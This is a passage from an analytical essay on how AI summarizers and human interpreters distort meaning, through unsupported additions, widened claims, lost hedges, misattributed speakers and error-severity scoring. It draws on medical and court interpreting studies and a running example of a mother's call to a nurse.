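Circumstantial inferences made up 38% of GPT-4 and Alpaca's errors, compared with 1% of BART's, partly because the newer models made fewer mistakes of other kinds. More than half of BART's errors were failures of logic, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, compared with 17% for GPT-4 and Alpaca. But the newer models also guessed more, since the drop in other mistakes can't account for the whole rise.

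Vančura's trainees changed in a similar way. Relationship additions grew from 6% of their additions at the start of the training to 18% at the end, which Vančura interprets as a possible sign that they were relying less on the speaker's exact words. An interpreter or model that restates the whole message has many more chances to invent a connection than one that copies phrases, though its version usually reads better.

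GPT-4 and Alpaca are several generations old, so the 23% is weak evidence about current models. Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unsupported causal relationships and unrelated background knowledge among the errors that summarization systems introduce.

### Broader words and broader claims

Every summary has to generalize, but interpreting research provides little evidence about how to do it well, because interpreters seldom need to. In *Text condensation in consecutive interpreting*, Dam studied five professionals who each interpreted a Spanish speech on drug policy into Danish after hearing it. Their versions were about 26% shorter than the original on average. Dam divided the speech into segments, each built around a verb, and found that the interpreters reworded only 3% of them in more general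 terms and absorbed another 1% into a broader concept. They also made 241 additions, but the great majority were single words such as "and" or "so". They shortened the speech mostly by keeping some of the speaker's words and dropping the rest, a method that can't reduce a call to 7% of its length and still cover most of its topics.

Replacing "cream" with "skin treatment" is a typical generalization, and whether it is legitimate depends on the sentence. Logicians have a rule for this. If every A is a B, then:

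- "some A" implies "some B"
- "no A" does not imply "no B"
- "every A" does not imply "every B"

Every cream is a skin treatment, so "The nurse advised a new skin treatment" follows from what the nurse said. "She has stopped skin treatment on his face" does not follow, because the mother may still be using a moisturizer there. After "stopped", as after "no", a general term can't safely replace a specific one. It also does not follow that the nurse said to use skin treatments for no more than 10 days, because the limit applied to one cream.

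The same two words are therefore harmless in one sentence and wrong in the other two. A legitimate generalization only leaves out detail from what the speaker said. If it becomes too vague to be useful, that is a problem of omission. The other kind adds to what the speaker said by extending the claim to cases the speaker never mentioned.

### How often models widen a claim

The best evidence on widened claims comes from summaries of scientific papers, where a finding about the people in a study easily becomes a claim about everyone with the same condition. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. The newest models, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

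They looked for conclusions that a summary had widened, which they called "generalized". A conclusion counted as generalized if it described a whole category instead of the people studied, as in "parental warmth is protective", put a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the newer models' 100 summaries had one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

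| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model tested with and without the request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy in the prompt may have led models to produce it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

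Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how many generalized conclusions they produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrowly avoided a significant difference. It produced 40 generalized conclusions, while ChatGPT-4.5's 41 counted as a significant increase. Both produced about twice as many as the abstracts.

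Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 100 full articles with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which doctors summarize new research for other doctors. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized conclusions, while the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times higher in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. A writer can evidently shorten a medical article without broadening its claims.

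The rates are less alarming than they look because they depend heavily on tense. In the older models' results, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that shifted from past to present tense, for every model and every prompt. Statements about whole categories are in the present tense by definition, so a summary could hardly count as over-generalized without that shift. The newer models' results don't include this breakdown.

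Some of the changes are slight. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which few readers would notice. Llama 3.3 went much further with a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The trial found that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. A measure that counts both changes equally shows how often summaries broaden claims, but not how much it matters.

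More recent studies of science summaries measure contradictions and vocabulary instead. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark in which models summarize papers at several lengths, reports that its five models' shorter and longer versions contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time. But a widened claim usually doesn't contradict the narrower one, so this low rate doesn't show that the models avoided widening claims. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss kept closely to the original vocabulary in very short summaries. That should help preserve doses and durations, although the surgery example shows that changing one word can widen a claim.

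These studies cover written research, so their rates may not hold for conversations, but all three changes could plausibly occur in a summary of the call. The nurse's limit on one cream could become a rule about creams in general. "He has had a rash for three days" could become "He gets rashes", which makes a single episode sound like a chronic condition. The mother's uncertain report of an allergy could become "He should avoid penicillin", a recommendation nobody made.

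### When an addition helps

Some additions improve communication, and a few are unavoidable. Major and Napier's interpreter who turned "dairy" into milk, cheese and yoghurt helped the patient answer the doctor's question. Four of Bozok and Kıncal's students added an object after the verb "leave" because the Turkish equivalents usually need one. A summarizer may also need to add information. The mother may never say "I am his mother", and the nurse's role may appear only in the clinic's phone records, but a summary that leaves both out is hard to follow.

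Ferracane and colleagues accept circumstantial inferences in everyday conversation for a similar reason. Friends leave out what they both know, and a reader who doesn't know it may need somebody to fill it in. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that science needs generalizations and that the public wants to know what a result means now, beyond the people in one study. But they object to a model generalizing when the user asked only for a summary of what the researchers wrote.

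The case for helpful additions depends on whether anyone can catch a wrong one. If the patient in the dairy example ate no cheese, she could tell the doctor at once. The mother isn't there when the doctor reads the summary, so she can't explain that the sister is her stepdaughter. The case also depends on the stakes. Ferracane and colleagues point out that inferring diabetes from a conversation about blood sugar is more consequential than inferring that two people are related. A wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record for years.

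A clinic can often get the benefit of an addition without the risk by putting it outside the summary. If it wants parents to know what counts as a fever, it can print the temperature below the summary as the clinic's own advice. The mother then gets the number, and the doctor can still see that the nurse never mentioned it.

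## Speaker, certainty and speech act

A summary can cover every topic on a call and still mislead the reader about who said something, how sure they were, or what they were doing by saying it, such as asking, promising or refusing (what linguists call a speech act). These mistakes are easy to overlook because the summary still contains the right topics and most of the right words.

### Who answers for the words

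The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the role of speaker into three. The animator produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is committed to what they mean. One person usually fills all three roles. But in an example from Metzger's *Participation Frameworks*, a stand-in who reads out a politician's statement is the animator, while the politician is the principal.

Wadensjö applies these roles to interpreting. An interpreter who renders the mother's remarks chooses the wording, but the mother remains the principal. An interpreter can also become the principal herself. At a Swedish police station, a Russian-speaking woman applying for a residence permit said she would have to "retrain" herself. The officer asked whether she meant learning Swedish or taking a refresher course, since to him the word suggested a different profession. Instead of passing the question on, the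 interpreter replied that it was her own fault and that this was just what the woman had in mind, without making clear which option "this" referred to. In fact her translation had been right, and it was the applicant's answer that had been unclear. The interpreter told Wadensjö afterwards that she was annoyed with herself.

The model writes every sentence of a summary, so a reader may take the asthma theory as the clinic's view unless the summary attributes it to the mother.

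Attributions can also be wrong. In a mock medical interview that Metzger analyzed, a student interpreter produced 15 utterances of her own, four of which only identified who was speaking, usually by pointing. Metzger considers the interpreter the principal of such utterances because she is responsible if she points to the wrong person. Every "the mother said" in an AI summary is likewise the summarizer's own statement, since nobody on the call said it.

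### What the third person changes

An interpreter who speaks in the first person can keep a question as a question and a promise as a promise. A summary turns both into statements about the speakers, so the summarizer has to judge what each speaker was doing and choose a verb such as "asked", "promised", "agreed" or "warned".

Summaries can also lose hedges. "The mother reports that she thinks he is allergic to penicillin" has two reporting verbs, and anyone tidying the sentence will want to cut one. If they cut "thinks", the summary no longer shows that she is unsure.

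### The wrong speaker

Suppose a summary of the call states that the nurse suspects the old cream caused the sister's asthma. The theory is the same, but it now seems to have a professional's support, so the doctor may take it more seriously.

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described one draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Another draft included a discussion of chemotherapy orders from when a nurse came in about a different patient. The interviews show that AI scribes make these errors in ordinary use, but not how often.

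Some of the errors start before the summarizing model runs, when transcription software labels a remark with the wrong speaker. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of meeting transcription, points out that a language model can sometimes compensate for wrong labels when it writes the summary. If the transcript attributes "my son's rash" to the nurse, a model could work out that the mother said it. It would have more trouble with "He's allergic to penicillin, I think", which either of them might have said.

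A summary can also attribute an interpreter's word choice to the patient. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical visits in English and Spanish with 20 scripted interpreting errors, and recorded them for two AI scribes. In one visit, the Spanish-speaking patient described an itchy throat and the interpreter said "burning". Both scribes' notes recorded a burning throat, and one stated that the patient had reported it.

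One scribe's notes contained eight of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's side and three of the ten on the clinician's side. The other scribe's notes contained all ten from the patient's side and two from the clinician's. The test was small and used August 2025 versions of the scribes, but it suggests that a note can attribute words to a patient that the patient never used.

### A claim reported as fact

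Researchers disagree about whether presenting a speaker's claim as fact is an error. Ramnath and colleagues say it depends on the stakes, but they note that DialSummEval, an earlier dataset of dialogue summaries, doesn't treat it as an error.

The answer should also depend on what the speaker could know. The mother knows whether she has stopped using a cream, and a doctor would normally take her word for it. She doesn't know what caused her daughter's or stepdaughter's asthma, so the summary should attribute the explanation to her. The penicillin allergy falls between these two cases, because she may be repeating what a doctor told her, or she may have noticed a rash after taking antibiotics and drawn her own conclusion.

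### Lost hedges

The earlier 40-word summary turned "allergic to penicillin, I think" into "He has a penicillin allergy". Court interpreters are not allowed to make that kind of change. Guidance from the Delaware Courts gives the example of a witness saying, "I don't know ... I suppose ... yes, I think I saw him there." An interpreter who renders only "I think I saw him there" keeps one hedge, but under the guidance this is still inaccurate because the witness was less sure than that.

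Language models often make such changes even when they don't need to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and the model's paraphrase stated it as the explanation.

Belem and colleagues define the change in certainty as

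δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewritten text sounds more certain. They didn't try to measure c directly. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two texts in both orders, without knowing which was the original. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
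|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. News rewriting was the worst case, partly because some models used the style of science journalism, with verbs such as "discovered". Simplifying a radiology sentence for a patient usually changed certainty less than paraphrasing it did.

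The percentages are less reliable than they look. People who compared the same kind of pairs agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judge model matched the consensus better than the average person did. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained an expression such as "suggests", so a model would have fewer hedges to lose in ordinary text. The experiment also didn't involve summarizing conversations. A summarizer has a word limit, which is another reason to drop "I think".

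Repeated paraphrasing makes the problem worse, at least for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Repeatedly compacting an AI agent's conversation could remove the doubts its users expressed in the same way.

Prompts asking the models to preserve certainty reduced changes in certainty but didn't eliminate them. Making the models always choose the most likely next word increased these changes. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0, which has much the same effect, made over-generalized conclusions less common. A developer who lowers the temperature to reduce one kind of distortion may therefore increase another.

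### Hesitation and credibility

A hedge can also affect how far people trust the speaker. In *The Discourse of Court Interpreting* (2004), Hale studied 17 hearings in New South Wales local courts, where interpreters worked between English-speaking lawyers and Spanish-speaking witnesses. The interpreters were often faithful to the content of the testimony but not to its style. They left out many of the witnesses' hedges, pauses and repetitions, and added hesitations of their own when they had trouble interpreting. Hale concludes in *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses* (2002) that such changes can help or harm a witness.

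Hale tested whether style affected listeners by having them rate different versions of the same testimony. Bilingual listeners compared the Spanish originals with the interpreters' English, and law students compared different English renditions. Both groups rated witnesses as more credible, competent and intelligent when the speech was fluent and confident. Renditions that kept the witness's hesitations received ratings similar to the original's. An Open University course describes an experiment on politeness, in which mock jurors thought better of a witness when the interpreter turned "No" into "No, sir".

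Angermeyer (2005), reviewing Hale's book, objects that it makes quantitative claims without tests of statistical significance. He also disputes its recommendation that interpreters reproduce a witness's style, including grammatical errors. People who hesitate or speak a nonstandard dialect may seem less credible without being less truthful, and an interpreter who imitates them could pass a prejudice on to the jury.

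That is a good reason for a summary to leave out "um" and false starts, but not the mother's doubt about the allergy. A summarizer can keep her doubt without imitating how she expressed it, for example by writing "possible penicillin allergy, never tested".

Hale chose local courts because they made audio recordings. In the higher courts, stenographers took down only the interpreter's English, so nobody could check later whether the witness had hesitated. A clinic that keeps the AI summary but deletes the recording has the same problem.

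Removing hesitation may also affect how an AI model judges a speaker. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) asked a model to classify 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which they had labelled as misleading. The model missed one of the 64 when given full transcripts and 32 when given summaries by a small 2024 model.

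Relative to length, the summaries had at least four fifths fewer conversational hedges such as "kind of" and "I wonder", while formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common. Words of certainty also became rarer, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made misleading speakers seem more coherent and authoritative. This is plausible, but the summaries also lost a lot of other content, which could explain some of the missed videos.

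### A question turned into a statement

An answer such as "No" means little without its question. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* (Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues, 2022) is based on recordings of 19 interpreted dementia assessments at a memory clinic in southern Sweden. In one, a clinician working through a questionnaire about depression and anxiety asked, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned this into a statement in Arabic, "You no longer care about your looks." The patient said "No", and the interpreter relayed that answer to the clinician.

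As an answer to the question, "No" means that the patient still cares. As a response to the statement, it could be a denial or a resigned agreement. The clinician heard only the first meaning and had no reason to ask again, although the answer counted towards an assessment of the patient's mental health. However, the published transcript doesn't mark intonation, and a rising tone can be enough to turn a statement into a question in spoken Arabic. The interpreter may therefore have changed less than the English translation suggests.

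Hale found changes in the other direction. Lawyers cross-examining a witness often make statements that demand a response, such as "I put it to you that ...". Interpreters sometimes turned these into ordinary questions, which put less pressure on the witness.

AI scribes can also pair an answer with the wrong question. In one of Rabotin and colleagues' staged visits, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood in the stool. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said "No". Both scribes recorded that the patient had neither, apparently because they matched the patient's answer to the clinician's English question instead of the interpreter's. Black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding, and a doctor reading the note would think the patient had ruled them out. One of the notes used the standard medical phrase "denies black stools", which implies that somebody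 asked the patient about them.

A summarizer can also turn a question into a fact by attributing it to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, warns that a clinician's question may be recorded as something the patient reported. If the nurse had asked, "Is it itchy?", the note might say that the mother described an itchy rash. That statement reads naturally, so the doctor would have no reason to doubt it.

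### Promises and disagreements

"The nurse advised the mother about school" turns the nurse's promise to check with the doctor into an answer, so the nurse loses a reminder to check. "The school question will be checked" keeps the promise but omits who made it, so everyone can more easily assume that someone else will do it.

A summarizer can make the opposite mistake and strengthen a promise. If the nurse had said, "I'll try to catch the doctor today", and the summarizer wrote that the clinic would give an answer today, the summary would contain a stronger promise than the nurse made.

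A summary can lose disagreement just as easily. Suppose the nurse had responded to the asthma theory with "Right, okay". People often say this just to show they are listening, but a summarizer could report that the nurse agreed. Or suppose the mother had said of the new cream, "I'd rather not, but if you think so." "They agreed on a new cream" would be accurate in a narrow sense, but a doctor who later found that the rash hadn't improved would have no hint that the mother might not be using it.

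Plural subjects such as "they" and "the team" are risky because they attribute a single opinion to several people. Ramnath and colleagues would probably classify false agreement as changed meaning, the category their LLM judges were worst at detecting. They don't count false agreement separately, so their study doesn't show how common it is.

### A shift in framing

Reporting verbs can also convey an attitude. "The mother reports", "the mother claims" and "the mother insists" could all introduce the same remark, but the last two invite the doctor to doubt her. Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) describes a similar effect in ordinary storytelling, where a woman who quotes her husband also takes a position on what he said.

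Interpreters may soften a remark to avoid conflict. The applicant at the Swedish police station said that medicine was probably less developed in Sweden than in the Soviet Union. The interpreter said in Swedish that medical development was "not at the same level as in the USSR", so it is less clear which country the applicant thought was ahead.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared the tone of 1,000 broadcast interviews with the tone of four models' summaries of them. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries differed from the interview in whether they were positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 9% to 13% of the summaries made a negative interview neutral, and 7% to 9% made a neutral one negative. Switches between positive and negative were rare.

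The models were small or old. Another language model classified the tone, so some of the apparent shifts may come from inconsistent classification. Tone is also only part of framing. A summary could change "claims" to "admits" without becoming more negative overall.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used a broader measure that includes selective emphasis. They found that many of the 27 models they tested wrote summaries with more framing than human-written ones, especially on science and public health. The summaries were of news articles, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries of conversations.

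### How much attribution is enough?

One objection is that nobody would want to read a summary written this way. This example is accurate but very tedious: "The mother said that the rash had begun three days ago. She said that it might have been four. She said that she thought he was allergic."

But a summary doesn't need an attribution in every sentence. "The mother reports" at the start can cover both when the rash began and where she has stopped using the cream. The summary needs a new signal only when the speaker changes or becomes less sure, when a claim goes beyond what the speaker could know, or when someone else on the call disagrees.

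The signal can add just one word, as when "He has a penicillin allergy" becomes "She thinks he's allergic to penicillin". Layout can also help, because a reader will apply a label such as "Mother reports" to everything listed after it. The earlier 40-word summary begins with "The mother reports", but that phrase applies only to the first sentence, so the doctor could think the allergy in the second came from the boy's medical record.

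This version is also exactly 40 words long:

> The mother reports that her son has had a rash for 3–4 days and may be allergic to penicillin, though he hasn't been tested. She says she stopped using the old cream only on his face, and she blames it for his sister's asthma. The nurse advised using the new cream twice daily for a maximum of 10 days and calling back if he has a fever. The nurse will ask the doctor about school.

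This version is less pleasant to read, and "3–4 days" loses a little of the meaning of "three days ago, maybe four". But it keeps the mother's doubt about the allergy and her correction about the cream, and it includes the fever, which the earlier version left out.

For a few remarks, quoting the exact words may be safest. Bø (2025), in *Constructed dialogue in signed-to-spoken interpreting*, cites the linguist Deborah Tannen's observation that people who quote a past conversation construct it from memory. A model with a transcript can instead copy the words directly, such as "I think, he was never tested", and software can check that the quotation matches the transcript.

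An opening attribution is lost when only part of the summary is copied. If the clinic's software copies "penicillin allergy" into the allergy field of the boy's record, it leaves out "Mother reports". Any claim likely to be copied this way needs to include who said it and how certain it is in the same phrase, such as "possible penicillin allergy (mother's report, untested)".

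## Severity: how much an error matters

A count of errors gives a dangerous mistake the same weight as a trivial one. *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology* describes a test of translating earbuds and smart glasses for use in a nose and sinus clinic. Both handled terms such as "nasal polyps" well. In Mandarin, "blowing your nose" came out as "blowing with wind", which a patient would probably find odd and ask about. In another case, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction. Each mistake affects only a few words, but a patient could act on the reversed instruction without suspecting anything.

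Medical researchers have rated interpreting errors by how much each could affect the patient's care. These ratings are more useful than raw error counts, but they depend on how serious the researchers think an error must be to matter.

### Similar counts, different percentages

*Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care* (Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues) analyzed 38 visits that the researchers recorded in 2007 and 2008 at an American clinic for immigrants and refugees. The researchers wanted best-case conditions, so the interpreters were trained and experienced, the patients already knew their doctors, and nobody had a new diagnosis to discuss. *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance in the Medical Encounters* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in California.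 Professional interpreters worked in 27 of those visits, mostly by video. In the other five, a nurse with no training in interpreting or one of the patient's adult children interpreted.

Jackson and colleagues report that 31% of utterances contained an alteration and that 5% of the alterations were clinically significant. The second figure appears to be a mistake in the paper's abstract, because the results table gives 5% as a share of *utterances*, or about 16% of the alterations (5 ÷ 31). Nápoles and colleagues report 27 errors per visit, of which 7.1% were moderately or highly significant. The table below presents both studies' results in comparable form, with some figures calculated from the published ones.

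| | Jackson and colleagues | Nápoles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per visit | 35 | 27 |
| Errors per 100 utterances | 31 | 30 |
| Clinically significant errors per 100 utterances | 5 | 2 |
| Clinically significant share of all errors | About 16% | 7% |
| Clinically significant errors per visit | 5 or 6 | About 2 |

Jackson's interpreters seem to have made nearly three times as many serious errors per visit, although the headline figures of 5% and 7.1% alone would suggest that they made fewer. Jackson and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call their 5% ten times lower than the rate in the 2003 study by Flores and colleagues, because that rate was a share of errors.

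Even the rows about total errors measure slightly different things. Jackson and colleagues counted every alteration, including several in one utterance, while Nápoles and colleagues recorded only the most serious error in an utterance.

### Where to draw the line

The larger difference is in what "clinically significant" means. In both studies, two doctors judged this from transcripts. Jackson's doctors made a yes-or-no decision about whether a change was non-trivial and could affect the medical history, diagnosis, treatment or patient education. Nápoles's doctors used four grades: insignificant, mild, moderate and high. The 7.1% covers only the top two grades, so it excludes errors the doctors rated mild.

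There were a lot of those. The paper doesn't give their number, but it does give an average rating of 1.67 on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 4 (high). Let *m* be the share of errors that the doctors rated as mild. If all the more serious errors were moderate, then

1 × (0.929 − *m*) + 2 × *m* + 3 × 0.071 = 1.67

which gives *m* ≈ 0.53. If they were all highly significant instead, *m* would be about 0.46. So around half of the errors were mildly significant, and including them would raise the 7.1% to somewhere between 53% and 60%. That is close to the 63% in the 2003 Flores study. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies could come from the choice of threshold, though their patients and interpreters also differed.

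The examples show how debatable the grades are. One patient said that his chest did not hurt but he felt as if he couldn't breathe, and the interpreter told the doctor that he had chest pain. Nápoles and colleagues give this as a moderately significant error, although it could easily change which tests a doctor orders. In their example of a highly significant error, the doctor said to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four, which could raise the daily dose of acetaminophen from 4 grams, the usual adult maximum, to 6.

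Jackson and colleagues also found that about a fifth of the alterations they classed as significant were helpful, which a severity scale running only from harmless to dangerous can't record. In one visit, a doctor recommended a second cataract operation, and the interpreter passed this on and then told the doctor in English that the obstacle was money. She had been at an earlier appointment where staff suggested that the patient see a social worker about insurance. The doctor needed to know this, although an interpreter under a strict code shouldn't volunteer it.

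How much an error matters also depends on the setting. Jackson and colleagues cite an earlier study at the same medical center of conferences with the families of intensive care patients. In those conferences, 78% of the interpreters' alterations had potential clinical consequences. The topics were complex and the doctors had not met the patients before, so an omission that would be harmless at a routine blood pressure check could affect a treatment decision.

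These percentages are based on the doctors' judgments of the harm an error could have caused. The studies did not follow the patients to find out whether the errors harmed them.

More recent work still uses different measures. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, compared translations of 14 passages of doctors' speech into six languages. A clinician found clinically significant errors in 28 of the app's 84 translations (33.3%) and 4 of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%). These figures count passages, which averaged 78.5 words, so a passage with one dangerous error counts the same as a passage with three. The similarity between the interpreters' 4.8% and Jackson's 5% therefore doesn't show that the two groups performed equally well.

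### Which errors do the most damage

Severity ratings change which types of error seem most worrying. In Nápoles and colleagues' study, 13% of substitutions were serious (rated moderately or highly significant), about twice the 6% rate for omissions. But the interpreters made 565 omissions and only 108 substitutions, so omissions still accounted for roughly 34 of the 62 serious errors, and substitutions for 14. None of the 28 personal opinions that interpreters added were rated serious.

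A low percentage of serious errors can also hide a large number of them. The untrained interpreters made about 64 errors per visit, of which 8% were serious, and the professionals on video made about 19, of which 7% were serious. These percentages are almost the same, but they work out at about five serious errors per visit for the untrained interpreters and one or two for the professionals on video. With only five visits in the untrained group, the numbers are rough. (The paper also says that in-person professionals had significantly lower odds of a serious error than untrained interpreters, but its own confidence interval includes no difference.)

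Training may affect how serious interpreters' errors are as well as how many they make. Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues (2023), in *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, review a study in which 2% of errors by interpreters with more than 100 hours of training had potential clinical consequences, compared with 12% of errors by interpreters with less. Perhaps trained interpreters know better which parts are most important to get right.

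### A weighted score

The percentage of serious errors leaves out minor ones, and a total error count gives every error the same weight. Ding tried to avoid both problems by using a single weighted score to compare five machine interpreting systems with 26 human interpreters (14 professionals and 12 advanced students) in a study published in November 2026. The test material was a prepared speech about AI by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

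Ding and a second experienced interpreter divided each recording into two texts, and each text into about 25 segments with one key message apiece. An error is major if a reasonable listener would miss the key message or get it wrong. It is minor if it only costs some precision or supporting detail. Leaving out one item from a list is usually minor, for example, but becomes major if that item is the point of the sentence. The score is

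score = major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

and a lower score is better. The 5 comes from ten working interpreters, whom Ding asked how many minor errors would do as much damage as one major error. Five was both the most common answer and the median. A large evaluation of machine translation in 2021 had arrived at the same ratio because it produced the most stable rankings, though a stable ranking isn't necessarily a correct one.

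On the second half of Sunak's speech, the strongest machine, which Ding calls System B, made 5 major and 10 minor errors, for a score of 5 + 10 ÷ 5 = 7.0. Human 001, one of the better interpreters, scored 7.6, slightly worse than the machine.

That order depends on the weight of 5 given to major errors. Ding's table for this text lists only some types of error, but it shows that Human 001 made at least 3 major and 17 minor errors. Only two combinations fit both those minimums and the score of 7.6: 3 major and 23 minor errors, or 4 major and 18 minor. The next table recalculates both scores with other weights. These calculations use the published figures but are not Ding's.

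| Minor errors equal to one major error | System B | Human 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | 10.0 or 10.7 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.3 or 5.8 |
| Minor errors ignored | 5 | 3 or 4 |

If a major error counts as ten minor ones, the interpreter scores better. The ranking reverses at a ratio of 6.5 or 8, depending on which of the two totals is right. Ten interpreters' informal estimates aren't enough to determine whether a major error is worth five minor ones or eight, so the reasonable conclusion is that the two performances were about equally good by this measure.

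Ding tested how far the overall results depended on the weight. On the speech, System B beat 21 of the 26 interpreters at 5:1, 18 at 10:1, and 15 when only major errors counted. On the interview, it beat between three and six of them, whatever the weight. The main finding, that the best machine was competitive on the speech and weak on the interview, therefore doesn't depend on the 5:1 weight, although the machine's exact rank on the speech does.

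### Equal scores for different errors

System B and the best interpreters reached similar scores in very different ways. Ding compared the machine with the eight strongest human performances on the second half of the speech:

| Type of error | System B | Average of eight interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Major error of meaning or logic | 4 | 1.2 |
| Minor shift of meaning | 9 | 2.4 |
| Minor omission | 0 | 5.9 |
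| Omitted list item | 0 | 4.5 |

The machine left out almost nothing but distorted more than the interpreters, who dropped details and items from lists but mostly kept the message. The interview produced the same pattern, with more errors. In the interview, the three best machines averaged 11 major errors of meaning and 0.33 major omissions each, while the four interpreters with the closest scores averaged 5.75 major errors of meaning and 5.5 major omissions.

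The machines made some distortions that no interpreter made. When Amodei said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. One system mistook "engineering leads" at Anthropic for "engineering leaks" and produced a statement about leaked information. When the interviewee said "thank you for having me" and the interviewer replied "Not at all," System B merged the two turns and translated them as thanks for not having the speaker there.

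Ding argues that an omitted detail leaves listeners with less information, whereas a distortion gives them wrong information without warning. The argument is persuasive for details, but Ding didn't test it with listeners, and it doesn't hold for major omissions. A mother who never hears that she should call back about a fever also has no warning that anything is missing, and may wrongly conclude that there was nothing to watch for.

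On the second half of the speech, the eight interpreters with the worst scores made about nine major omissions each, six times as many as the top eight, but fewer than twice as many minor ones. Good interpreters also omit a lot, but they choose better what to leave out, and a total count of omissions mostly hides this difference.

The study has several limits. It used one speech and one interview, so the difference between them could come from the speaker, the pace or a second voice, as well as from whether anyone had prepared. Each machine interpreted each text only once. Half of the human performances had live English captions, although the main pattern was the same with and without them. Ding was one of the two raters. Both raters knew some of the interpreters and probably recognized some of the machine output, especially from the interview.

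The raters first scored five human performances independently. Their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but with so few performances the plausible range runs from 0.74 to almost 1. They then produced the final scores by consensus, discussing each disagreement until they settled it, so those scores don't show how often two people would differ. They also rescored 20 human performances from transcripts instead of audio. The totals stayed close, but some individual labels changed. The overall scores are therefore probably more reliable than the breakdown by type, although the contrast between distortion and omission is too large to come from labelling alone.

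### Scoring a summary

Before anyone can use Ding's formula on a summary, it needs to be changed to ignore omissions that don't matter to the reader. A 40-word summary of the mother's call to the nurse leaves out dozens of small details on purpose. Counting 40 of them as minor omissions would add 8 points, which is more than System B's whole score on half a speech. With this scoring, the shortest summary would nearly always get the worst score.

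Which errors are major then depends on who the reader is, in line with Pym's view that severity depends on what the communication is for. The first 40-word summary of the call had four main faults. It stated the penicillin allergy as fact, did not reflect the mother's correction about the old cream, changed "no more than 10 days" to "for 10 days", and left out the fever.

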